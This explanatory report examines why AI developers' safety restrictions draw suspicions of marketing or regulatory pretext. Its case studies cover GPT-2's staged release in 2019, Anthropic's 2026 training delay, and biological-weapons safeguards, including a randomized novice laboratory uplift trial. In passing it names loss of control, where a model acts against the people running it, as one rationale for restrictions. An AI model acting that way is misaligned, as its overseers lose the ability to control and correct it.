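# Why safety restrictions on AI models are read as marketing or pretext

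## What developers restrict, and the two suspicions they meet

Companies that build large AI models sometimes withhold a model, limit who may use it or what it will answer, or delay training the next one. They usually cite either catastrophic misuse, where someone uses the model to cause mass harm, chiefly with biological or chemical weapons or large cyberattacks, or loss of control, where the model acts against the wishes of the people who run it. Many outside observers doubt these explanations. Some think the companies are advertising how powerful their products are, and others think they want to hold back competitors or shape the rules for their own industry. The trust gap is the difference between how developers explain their restrictions and how outsiders interpret them. It is widest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

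On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers' safeguards determine whether anyone can use an AI system to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and that the field had to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Anthropic wanted the time to tighten security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and that a thief could copy. It also wanted to improve alignment, the match between what a model does and what people intend.

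Anthropic's shares had begun trading eleven days earlier. A software developer answered the essay in a newsletter post, techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, writing that AI companies had been warning of danger since 2019 and that the "only new thing on November 30 is the ticker", meaning the stock symbol. Gary Marcus, an academic and a prominent critic of AI hype, had been blunter in June, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both talking of a possible slowdown and had both just filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing. He said the talk "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", as quoted in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*.

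The newsletter's writer admitted to having no proof that anyone timed the warnings. Responding on the timing, an Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company has been calling for regulation for several years (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Anthropic presents this long record as evidence of consistency, while the newsletter's writer sees it as the same message being repeated.

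### Kinds of restriction

A safety restriction is any limit a developer places, citing safety, on who may use a model, what it will answer, or when it is trained or released. There are five common kinds.

- A developer can withhold a release altogether. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.
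- It can limit access to selected organisations. Google kept its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public that same month, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported, and Anthropic had done much the same in April with Claude Mythos Preview.
- It can block topics. Anyone may use the model, but it refuses, say, to explain how to make a virus spread more easily.
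- It can reduce the quality of answers. A user who asks about a toxic compound gets a reply from a weaker model, or a vaguer reply, and may or may not learn of the switch.
- It can delay training, as Anthropic did in November.

Blocking often depends on a misuse classifier, a separate program that reads prompts or answers and stops those it judges dangerous. The model itself may be able to answer a blocked request. Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and stop some harmless ones, which are called false positives. A developer that sets a classifier to catch more dangerous requests will usually also get more false positives. Weak classifiers can also delay a model's release. When Amodei announced the training delay, he also said that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company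 Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Anthropic was holding those models back until it had better classifiers.

Developers explain why they restricted one model and not another in terms of a safety framework and uplift. A safety framework is a developer's own published set of rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. For weapons, the capability is usually uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools that person already had. Suppose a trained chemist with a library and a search engine has a 2% chance of making a nerve agent. If the model raises that chance to 10%, the uplift is large. If the chance stays at 2%, the model gives no uplift, however alarming its answers look. A frightening transcript is therefore weak evidence by itself, because it doesn't show what the person could have done without the model.

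The developer writes the framework, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It can also rewrite the framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Daily Sabah described the revised version as having one column for what the company will unilaterally refuse to do and another for what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but will not commit to avoiding alone.

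### Who hears what

Researchers get launch posts and system cards, the long technical documents that developers publish with a model to report its tests. Governments get testimony, private briefings and draft legislation. The public gets essays, interviews and social media posts. In September 2026, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also took their warnings to the United Nations. A company that sells shares must also describe its risks to investors.

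System cards contain the most evidence, but even long ones can be incomplete. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlighted a concession in Amodei's first essay on pacing, published that September. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, yet "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He offered this as a reason to let outside evaluators work inside the company. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, worked inside Anthropic from August to October. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to techtrenches.dev.

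The same newsletter post compares what Anthropic told different audiences about the training delay. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had "recently" chosen to put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft. This disclosure appeared among the risk factors, next to a warning that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. Five weeks later, the delay was the main subject of a public essay. The writer sees this as repackaging, which is fair. But the prospectus is also the best outside evidence that the delay happened, since a false statement there carries legal risk. The writer also accepts that "something was moved".

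Anthropic looks worse when its public statements are compared with what it pitched to Congress. In October Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been pitching to congressional staff, and the full text surfaced three days later. The bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states could add to. An Anthropic policy lead had said in the meantime that the company would revise the bill's language on state law, so Anthropic may have changed its position in response to criticism. People who already distrust the company will find it easier to believe that it was telling Congress one thing and the public another.

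### Marketing and pretext

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's work on risk and regulation draws two different accusations, "hype" and "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry or firm shapes rules to its own advantage.

On the marketing reading, a developer overstates a danger because the warning advertises how capable its model is. The Straits Times column *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* made this case in April 2026. Telling buyers and investors that a model can break into most software also tells them that the model is very good. The developer also gains credibility by admitting a danger. The column cites studies going back to the 1940s in which speakers were more persuasive, especially to sceptical audiences, when they admitted the weaknesses of their own case. The blog post *“Too Dangerous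 To Release” Is Becoming The New AI Marketing Strategy* likewise says of Mythos that withholding a model signals both responsibility and power.

On the pretext reading, a restriction or proposed rule serves a commercial or political aim, whether or not the danger is real. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has argued that Anthropic pushes for regulation with the hidden goal of sidelining competitors, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument. Amodei's proposed law would require testing, resident evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next. The newsletter's writer points out that a company fresh from an $81 billion share offering can carry those costs, while a laboratory still trying to reach the frontier would have to cover them with a fraction of the money. Other versions of the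 suspicion concern the safeguards themselves. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026), published on the day of the November essay, reported accusations from developers that Anthropic was interfering with competing AI projects. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, suspects that talk of future catastrophe has a political benefit because it draws attention away from the military use of AI and other harms that already exist.

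Those who read a restriction as marketing think the developer is exaggerating the danger. The pretext reading doesn't depend on how large the danger is, because a model might really help people build weapons and its developer might still favour the one remedy that happens to hurt its rivals. An independent test that confirmed the danger would therefore badly weaken the marketing reading but leave the pretext reading unaffected. Testing for a pretext means asking whom the restriction burdens, and whether a measure less convenient to the developer would have protected people as well.

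Press coverage often conflates the two suspicions. Small (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision,’* reported that Sacks and others accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" over Mythos. Small explained the phrase as using safety warnings as a marketing strategy, which is a different charge.

A warning that works as advertising may also be true. An honest developer with a dangerous model would have to say so, and buyers would still infer that the model was powerful. Even the Straits Times columnist who argued that Anthropic was selling fear called the company's evidence on Mythos "unsettling".

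### Sincerity, danger and effect

Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one. Does the developer believe its warning and act because of it? Is the danger about as large as the developer says? Does the restriction reduce the danger? A restriction can still reduce a danger that the developer has exaggerated, as long as some danger exists.

Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Suppose a company says its new model can break into the control systems of power stations, and so sells it only to twenty electricity firms. All eight combinations of answers are possible in this case.

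| Sincere? | Danger as large as claimed? | Restriction reduces it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The testers are alarmed, and right. The twenty firms use the model to repair their systems before attackers have anything like it. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The testers are right, but a rival puts an equally able model on open sale the same week. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The testers misread a trial. The model can only guess weak passwords, though the limit still spares a few small firms a break-in. |
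| Yes | No | No | The testers misread the trial, and free software guesses weak passwords just as well. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The managers think the warning is nonsense and issue it to impress investors. It turns out to be true, and the limit keeps the model from criminals. |
| No | Yes | No | The managers' nonsense turns out to be true, and criminals get in through a careless customer's account. |
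| No | No | Yes | The managers invent the danger. The model can only guess weak passwords, and the limit spares a few small firms a break-in. |
| No | No | No | The managers invent the danger, and free software does everything the model can do. |

Observers are spread across these combinations more widely than the word "marketing" suggests. Some accept the danger and find the restriction too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, commended Amodei for publishing his views but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than six weeks, and probably an international agreement.

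Others welcome a restriction without claiming to know how large the danger was. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the Science Media Centre published comments in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, said the company was right, as a carmaker would be right to hold back a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the decision great news and asked for independent oversight of how companies make such decisions.

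Developers sometimes concede that a restriction may not do enough. An Anthropic spokesperson said in November 2026 that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", in a statement reproduced in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. A company can still lose control of a model it never sells, or have its weights stolen.

### What a restriction costs

Outsiders cannot directly observe whether a company is sincere, but they can sometimes observe what it gives up to act on its claims. A costly signal is an act that supports a claim because someone who did not mean the claim would lose too much by doing it. For example, the owner of a used car might offer to pay for all repairs over two years. The promise costs little if the car is sound but is ruinous if it is a wreck, so owners of wrecks tend not to make it. The act must involve a greater loss for someone who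 is bluffing than for someone who is sincere, so a large loss alone is not enough. The formal account of signals appears with the comparison of the cases.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In a passage quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

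The objections are mostly that outsiders cannot check the delay. No outsider saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining starts, and a company that had to wait anyway, for chips or for staff, could announce the same delay without giving anything up. Anthropic had also released new versions of its best models on 9 November, so the products it was selling that quarter were not late. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's share price rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, because an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close of the same day, which obliges some funds to buy. The newsletter's writer, a critic of the company, says that one cannot tell how much of the rise was due to the essay.

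Even a critic who takes the danger very seriously considers Anthropic's record mixed. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that are hard to see from outside. It is therefore more useful to examine particular restrictions closely than to judge the company in general.

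The six cases run from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to the halted training runs and shelved releases of 2026, and the same questions apply to each. What did the developer claim, and on what evidence? What did it lose and gain from the restriction? How did critics interpret the decision at the time? What did people later learn about the danger and whether the restriction had reduced it?

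## GPT-2, 2019: the first model called too dangerous to release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in the same style for a page. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and its weights were 1.5 billion numbers, called parameters. The laboratory published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. Laboratories in the field routinely shared all three, as IEEE Spectrum has noted. Critics who in 2026 accuse developers of repeating an old routine of alarm followed by release are referring to GPT-2.

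### What OpenAI wrote and what newspapers printed

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason for withholding the model. It warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, flood social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing. The fear was that people would no longer be able to trust what they read, which is not catastrophic misuse in the sense that matters for the later cases.

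OpenAI was fairly frank about the model's weaknesses. Getting a good sample took a few tries, and even on familiar topics such as Brexit the model wrote reasonable text only about half the time. It sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI also admitted that it had picked the published samples by hand.

OpenAI's post does not contain the words "too dangerous". It called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI accepted that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the matter. Wired's headline was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". The Guardian's headline attributed the phrase to OpenAI: "may be too dangerous to release, say creators". pbokelly (2019) copied the Guardian's headline into a blog the next day.

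According to The Next Web, OpenAI later said it had not meant to claim that it knew GPT-2 was dangerous. It wasn't sure the model was safe, and it was worried about text generators in general. This defence is only partly convincing. In the opening paragraphs of its announcement, OpenAI both reported record results and said it was withholding the model for fear of misuse, so most readers would conclude that GPT-2 itself was dangerous.

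Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the post, later helped found Anthropic, so the long record of warnings that the company and its critics interpret differently goes back to GPT-2.

### Nine months of releases

OpenAI released the model in four sizes. It first listed the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later corrected them to the figures below.

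| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of output from all four sizes; private access to the two largest for selected partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Report on the release so far; a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Code, and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

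The August date comes from a feed copy of OpenAI's *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019), and the November date from ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019).

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, it introduced the idea of a staged release, in which a developer publishes larger and larger versions of a model and watches what happens after each. When OpenAI published the full model, it wrote that it had continued with its "original staged release plan", which makes the process sound more settled than it was.

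### The researchers' objections

Many machine-learning researchers were annoyed, in large part by how OpenAI had dealt with the press. It had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, and had let a few of them try the full model. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, wrote on Twitter that no researchers he knew of had seen the large model, "but journalists did. Yes, they intentionally blew it up". Machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. Embargoes are ordinary practice, as The Next Web pointed out, but a fear of misuse does not easily explain why reporters could use a model that academics could not study, since neither group was likely to use it for spam.

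The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that outsiders could not tell how advanced or frightening the model was, because OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of general risks and nothing resembling a rigorous risk assessment. EFF also disliked OpenAI's use of the term "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means keeping quiet about a flaw until the software's maker has fixed it. Nobody could issue a fix for convincing fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the rest.

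In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Hugh Zhang was more concerned about reproducibility. Researchers would believe OpenAI because of its reputation, he wrote, but it had earned that reputation with work that others could inspect, and less honest laboratories might start withholding their work too. He also argued that secrecy is the wrong defence against technologies that deceive. Restricting uranium makes people safer, but Photoshop did little damage because everyone knows that photographs can be faked, and Zhang expected public awareness to limit the harm from fake text too. If OpenAI still wanted a delay, he suggested that it commit to a release date. The Gradient also ran a reply defending OpenAI, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

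In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton allowed that the fake articles the model wrote may have really worried OpenAI's staff, but he also thought the laboratory had a history of publicising immature work by playing up its safety aspects. He was puzzled about what withholding the model could achieve, because he expected any of dozens of laboratories to make the same advance within a month or two.

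These critics mostly saw the decision to withhold the full model as marketing. The attention had some value to OpenAI, which ended its announcement by inviting readers to apply for jobs. But OpenAI also lost goodwill among the researchers it wanted to hire.

### A rehearsal for stronger models

OpenAI answered that it was trying out a norm. Its February post noted that researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long debated when to publish risky work, and OpenAI hoped its experiment would serve as a case study for AI. Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, explained this more fully that August in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He said that a field hoping to build far more capable systems would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and would have to create them where none existed.

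Some outsiders found this persuasive even though they doubted that caution was necessary for GPT-2 itself. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was not particularly useful in this case because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had also staged the release of Grover, a similar model it built with the University of Washington.

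A rehearsal argument justifies restricting a model that may be harmless, so evidence that the model is harmless cannot count against the argument. OpenAI could have avoided this problem by stating in February what result would make it call the experiment a failure, but it did not.

### The copies

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, but no one had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size. Within days, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, publicly released the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter version. They had no previous experience in language modelling and trained it by adapting Grover's code. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. *OpenGPT-2* reported scores close to the original's on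 most test datasets.

Connor Leahy also trained a copy and, after talking to other people about it, decided not to publish. In *Addendum* he wrote that his model had turned out weaker than OpenAI's, though someone might still have used it as a starting point for a better one.

OpenAI's restriction therefore kept a model of this quality out of public hands for about six months, and the last two and a half months before the November release protected very little. The value of the delay depends on whom it stopped. OpenAI had mentioned political groups that already ran fake accounts and teams of trolls. The $50,000 cost of training a copy would deter a lone prankster but hardly a government propaganda office, which could also have trained its copy in secret. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that he could exceed GPT-2's score on a set of standard tests for about $73,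 compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019 (Willison, 2026).

Delaying a release can fail much faster than this. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

A delay is also useful only if someone uses the time well. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI wanted time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It recruited four research institutions to study the model. Cohen argued that withholding the weights slowed this kind of defensive work, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own text. He was probably half right. OpenAI's detector used a different language model, RoBERTa, trained on samples of GPT-2's output, and outsiders could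 download such samples from May onward. But studying how the full model would behave after a propagandist retrained it required the weights.

### The final assessment

When OpenAI published the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no instances of either. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

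The research partners' results were less reassuring. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news articles written with GPT-2. In one group, 72% of readers judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first picked out the better samples to imitate a disinformation team, so the 72% does not measure the model's unaided writing. In a later Cornell survey, readers rated the text's credibility out of 10, giving the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model, since the 774-million version was already public.

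Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested misuse more directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2, training it further on chosen texts, and got it to produce propaganda for white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist positions. This showed that extremists could use the model, but not that it would help them more than writing the propaganda themselves.

OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. If 10 articles in 1,000 are machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds will catch nine or ten of the fakes but wrongly flag about 50 genuine articles, so most of its alarms will be false. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about one. OpenAI agreed that 95% was too low for a detector to work alone, but released the model anyway.

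### Exaggeration, precaution or rehearsal

The lack of harm from GPT-2 is consistent with three explanations. OpenAI may have exaggerated the danger, as those who call the delay marketing argue. The delay may have prevented harm by giving people time to prepare. Or the danger of this particular model may hardly have mattered, because the delay was meant as practice for later ones. Since the lack of harm doesn't show which explanation is right, each side in the dispute can keep citing GPT-2 as support.

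Better evidence could have helped distinguish between these accounts. If OpenAI had published a forecast in February of how much misuse it expected from a full release, people could have checked it after November. The Cornell studies compared GPT-2 with professional journalism, but the people OpenAI feared were already paying humans to write propaganda. A more useful test would have measured how much persuasive text a small team could produce in a week with and without the model. A neutral body could also have chosen who got early access, as *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* later proposed. Critics could then have consulted independent testers who did not have to worry about losing access if they published unflattering results.

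The students' copy created a rough natural experiment. From late August anyone could download a model about as good as the one OpenAI was withholding, and in November OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse. If the restriction had been preventing a lot of fake news, some of it should have appeared in those weeks. This is only weak evidence against the precaution account, because ten weeks is a short time, few people may have known about the copy, and detectors as poor as OpenAI's would have missed much machine-written text.

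The rehearsal account is the best-supported explanation of what OpenAI intended, because OpenAI called the decision an experiment on the first day, before anyone knew how it would turn out. But OpenAI could have meant the experiment seriously and still welcomed headlines that overstated the danger.

Clark returned to the subject in June 2024, in remarks that Willison (2024) quoted. He wrote that it is hard to know how severe the effects of imagined future risks will be, and that this becomes "a big problem" when people use those risks to justify present policy. He stood by the original recommendation that governments should monitor AI's capabilities and effects more systematically. But he urged extreme caution about giving governments further powers, because he did not expect them to hand those powers back.

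## Biological-weapons safeguards, 2025 and 2026: a danger that cannot be shown in public

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it feared spam and fake news, which people could look for after the release. By 2025, developers were restricting models for fear that someone would use them to make a biological weapon. Such an attack might never come, and a developer that waited for one would act too late. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards because they could not rule out the danger, and neither claimed to have demonstrated it.

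### Acting without proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These included misuse classifiers, which at first targeted only biological weapons, and tighter security around the model's weights. Anthropic's safety framework called for such protections once a model could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related test tasks, and some outside testers had told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

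OpenAI did much the same in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards for a model with that ability anyway. OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-5.

A developer can be 95% sure that its model is harmless and still be right to restrict it, for the same reason that people insure against unlikely losses. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer sees a 5% chance that its model gives novices serious help. If it does, the developer expects 1,000 deaths over the model's lifetime, and safeguards would prevent half of them. The safeguards then save 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 25 lives on average. The argument's weakness is that it justifies a restriction at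 almost any probability if the imagined disaster is large enough.

Anthropic's launch post says that its framework requires stricter protections when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company has "not yet determined" that the model is far enough below it. If the company's tests are too poor to rule out the danger, it must therefore apply the stricter protections.

Anthropic had decided to protect its next leading model this way before it knew whether the model would need it, because it wanted to be ready and to practice running the protections. The wish for practice resembles OpenAI's rehearsal argument for GPT-2. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, however, Anthropic named a finding that could reverse its decision. It might remove or loosen the protections if further tests, which Anthropic itself would judge, showed that Opus 4 fell short of the threshold.

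The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, praised OpenAI's precautionary approach in *Risky Business*. Boaz Barak of OpenAI admitted in a public post, which Fortune (2025) quoted, that the company could not be sure the model was dangerous, but wrote that releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

The doubts were less prominent in the press. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) includes "might" in its first sentence but not in its title. In an interview for TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said "we're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". He also said that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible", according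 to a copy of the article on Longterm Wiki. Both remarks are compatible with what the company wrote, but the one about COVID is much easier to remember.

### What outsiders cannot check

It is hard for developers to publish evidence about biological-weapons risks, because listing the steps at which a model helped most would show attackers what to ask. Anthropic withheld details of the threats it had prioritised, to avoid making attempts more likely. OpenAI included a summary of a longer internal report on its safeguards in its system card, but withheld details that attackers might use.

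These are good reasons for secrecy, but a developer with weak evidence could give the same ones, and its public documents would look much the same. Other AI risks raise the same problem. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what 200 of the world's largest companies disclose about AI risks, calls disclosure an imperfect proxy for what a company does. A company may disclose a risk without seriously managing it, or leave out one that it does manage.

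The developers also choose the thresholds, which contain no numbers. A model that raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2% has doubled it, and each company decides for itself whether this counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help. The person behind the website AI Safety Claims Analysis argued in a post on the release, *ChatGPT Agent*, that OpenAI's standard for securing such a model was so vague that a claim to have met it was "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

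A third difficulty is that developers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use substitute tests. Most of these measure how accurately a model answers questions. The results are hard to interpret, as OpenAI's were for ChatGPT agent.

- On 350 questions about fixing failed virology experiments, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. Every model OpenAI tested, even the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%.
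- On 108 questions about errors in laboratory protocols, it scored higher than the other models but lower than the median expert, who got 42%.
- SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. On 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually failed, ChatGPT agent failed too.
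- Seven experts spent three to five hours each with a version that had no safeguards. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could cost a semi-experienced person months of work and thousands of dollars.

This evidence fits OpenAI's cautious wording quite well. It shows that the model had become more useful to someone who already knew the field, but it leaves open whether a novice could use the answers to make a working pathogen. The outside testers at SecureBio also could not be sure they had seen the model at its best, because the product's behaviour apparently changed and its scores dropped while they were running two of their other tests.

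### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices on practical laboratory work as well as written questions. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks of work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without misuse classifiers and included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had restricted about five weeks before the trial began, and, from August, GPT-5. The trial therefore came close to a direct test of the developers' precautionary claims.

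The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure tiny volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a virus that does not cause disease, and measure a quantity of RNA. The researchers set the goals but supplied no protocols, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

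The researchers' main measure, which they registered in advance, was the share of people who completed the three core tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production). Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, with 68.8% of the AI group succeeding and 55.3% of the internet group. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap in cell culture was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion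 rate on 21 of them. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people using AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping them.

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

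They therefore combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, and the probability that it helped at all is about 86%. The researchers chose this analysis in response to the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than one registered beforehand.

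Both sides can fairly cite these results. Sceptics can point out that developers had warned about novices, yet novices with unrestricted models completed the core tasks no more often than novices with a search engine. Defenders of the safeguards can answer that the trial did not rule out a doubling, and that the developers had only ever said they could not rule out serious help. The trial does make a fivefold gain for novices on a typical task look very unlikely for the models of mid-2025, so anyone who took the warnings to mean that these models turned beginners into virologists was wrong. It is unclear whether a gain of 1.4 times would cross the developers' thresholds, because those thresholds are not expressed as numbers.

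A real project would be harder than the trial in several ways. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to join the steps together. But an attacker might have years instead of eight weeks, more practice with AI, or training in biology. OpenAI's experts had thought the real threat was a resourceful novice willing to persist. The researchers warned against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, and by the time they published, in February 2026, developers had moved on to stronger models.

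The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped pay for the trial, and employees of several developers advised on its design. The researchers say the funders had no authority over the design. The main result did not make the models look powerful. The trial also weakens the case for total secrecy. The researchers used a harmless virus and consulted an advisory board on the risks of publication, which allowed them to publish their success rates, methods and analysis code. A developer could report its own uplift trials in similar detail while withholding the dangerous details.

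### Stronger claims in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 system cards distinguish help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with new ones (CB-2). According to *CB Threat Models*, a third party's notes on the framework, CB-1 still concerns significant help to people with a basic technical education, so it is close to the 2025 threshold.

| Model, 2026 | Anthropic's judgement on chemical and biological weapons |
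|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Treated as CB-1 but not CB-2. Without safeguards, it can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" |
| Claude Sonnet 5, June | Limited uplift for people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, with some uncertainty |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Treated as CB-1 but not CB-2 |

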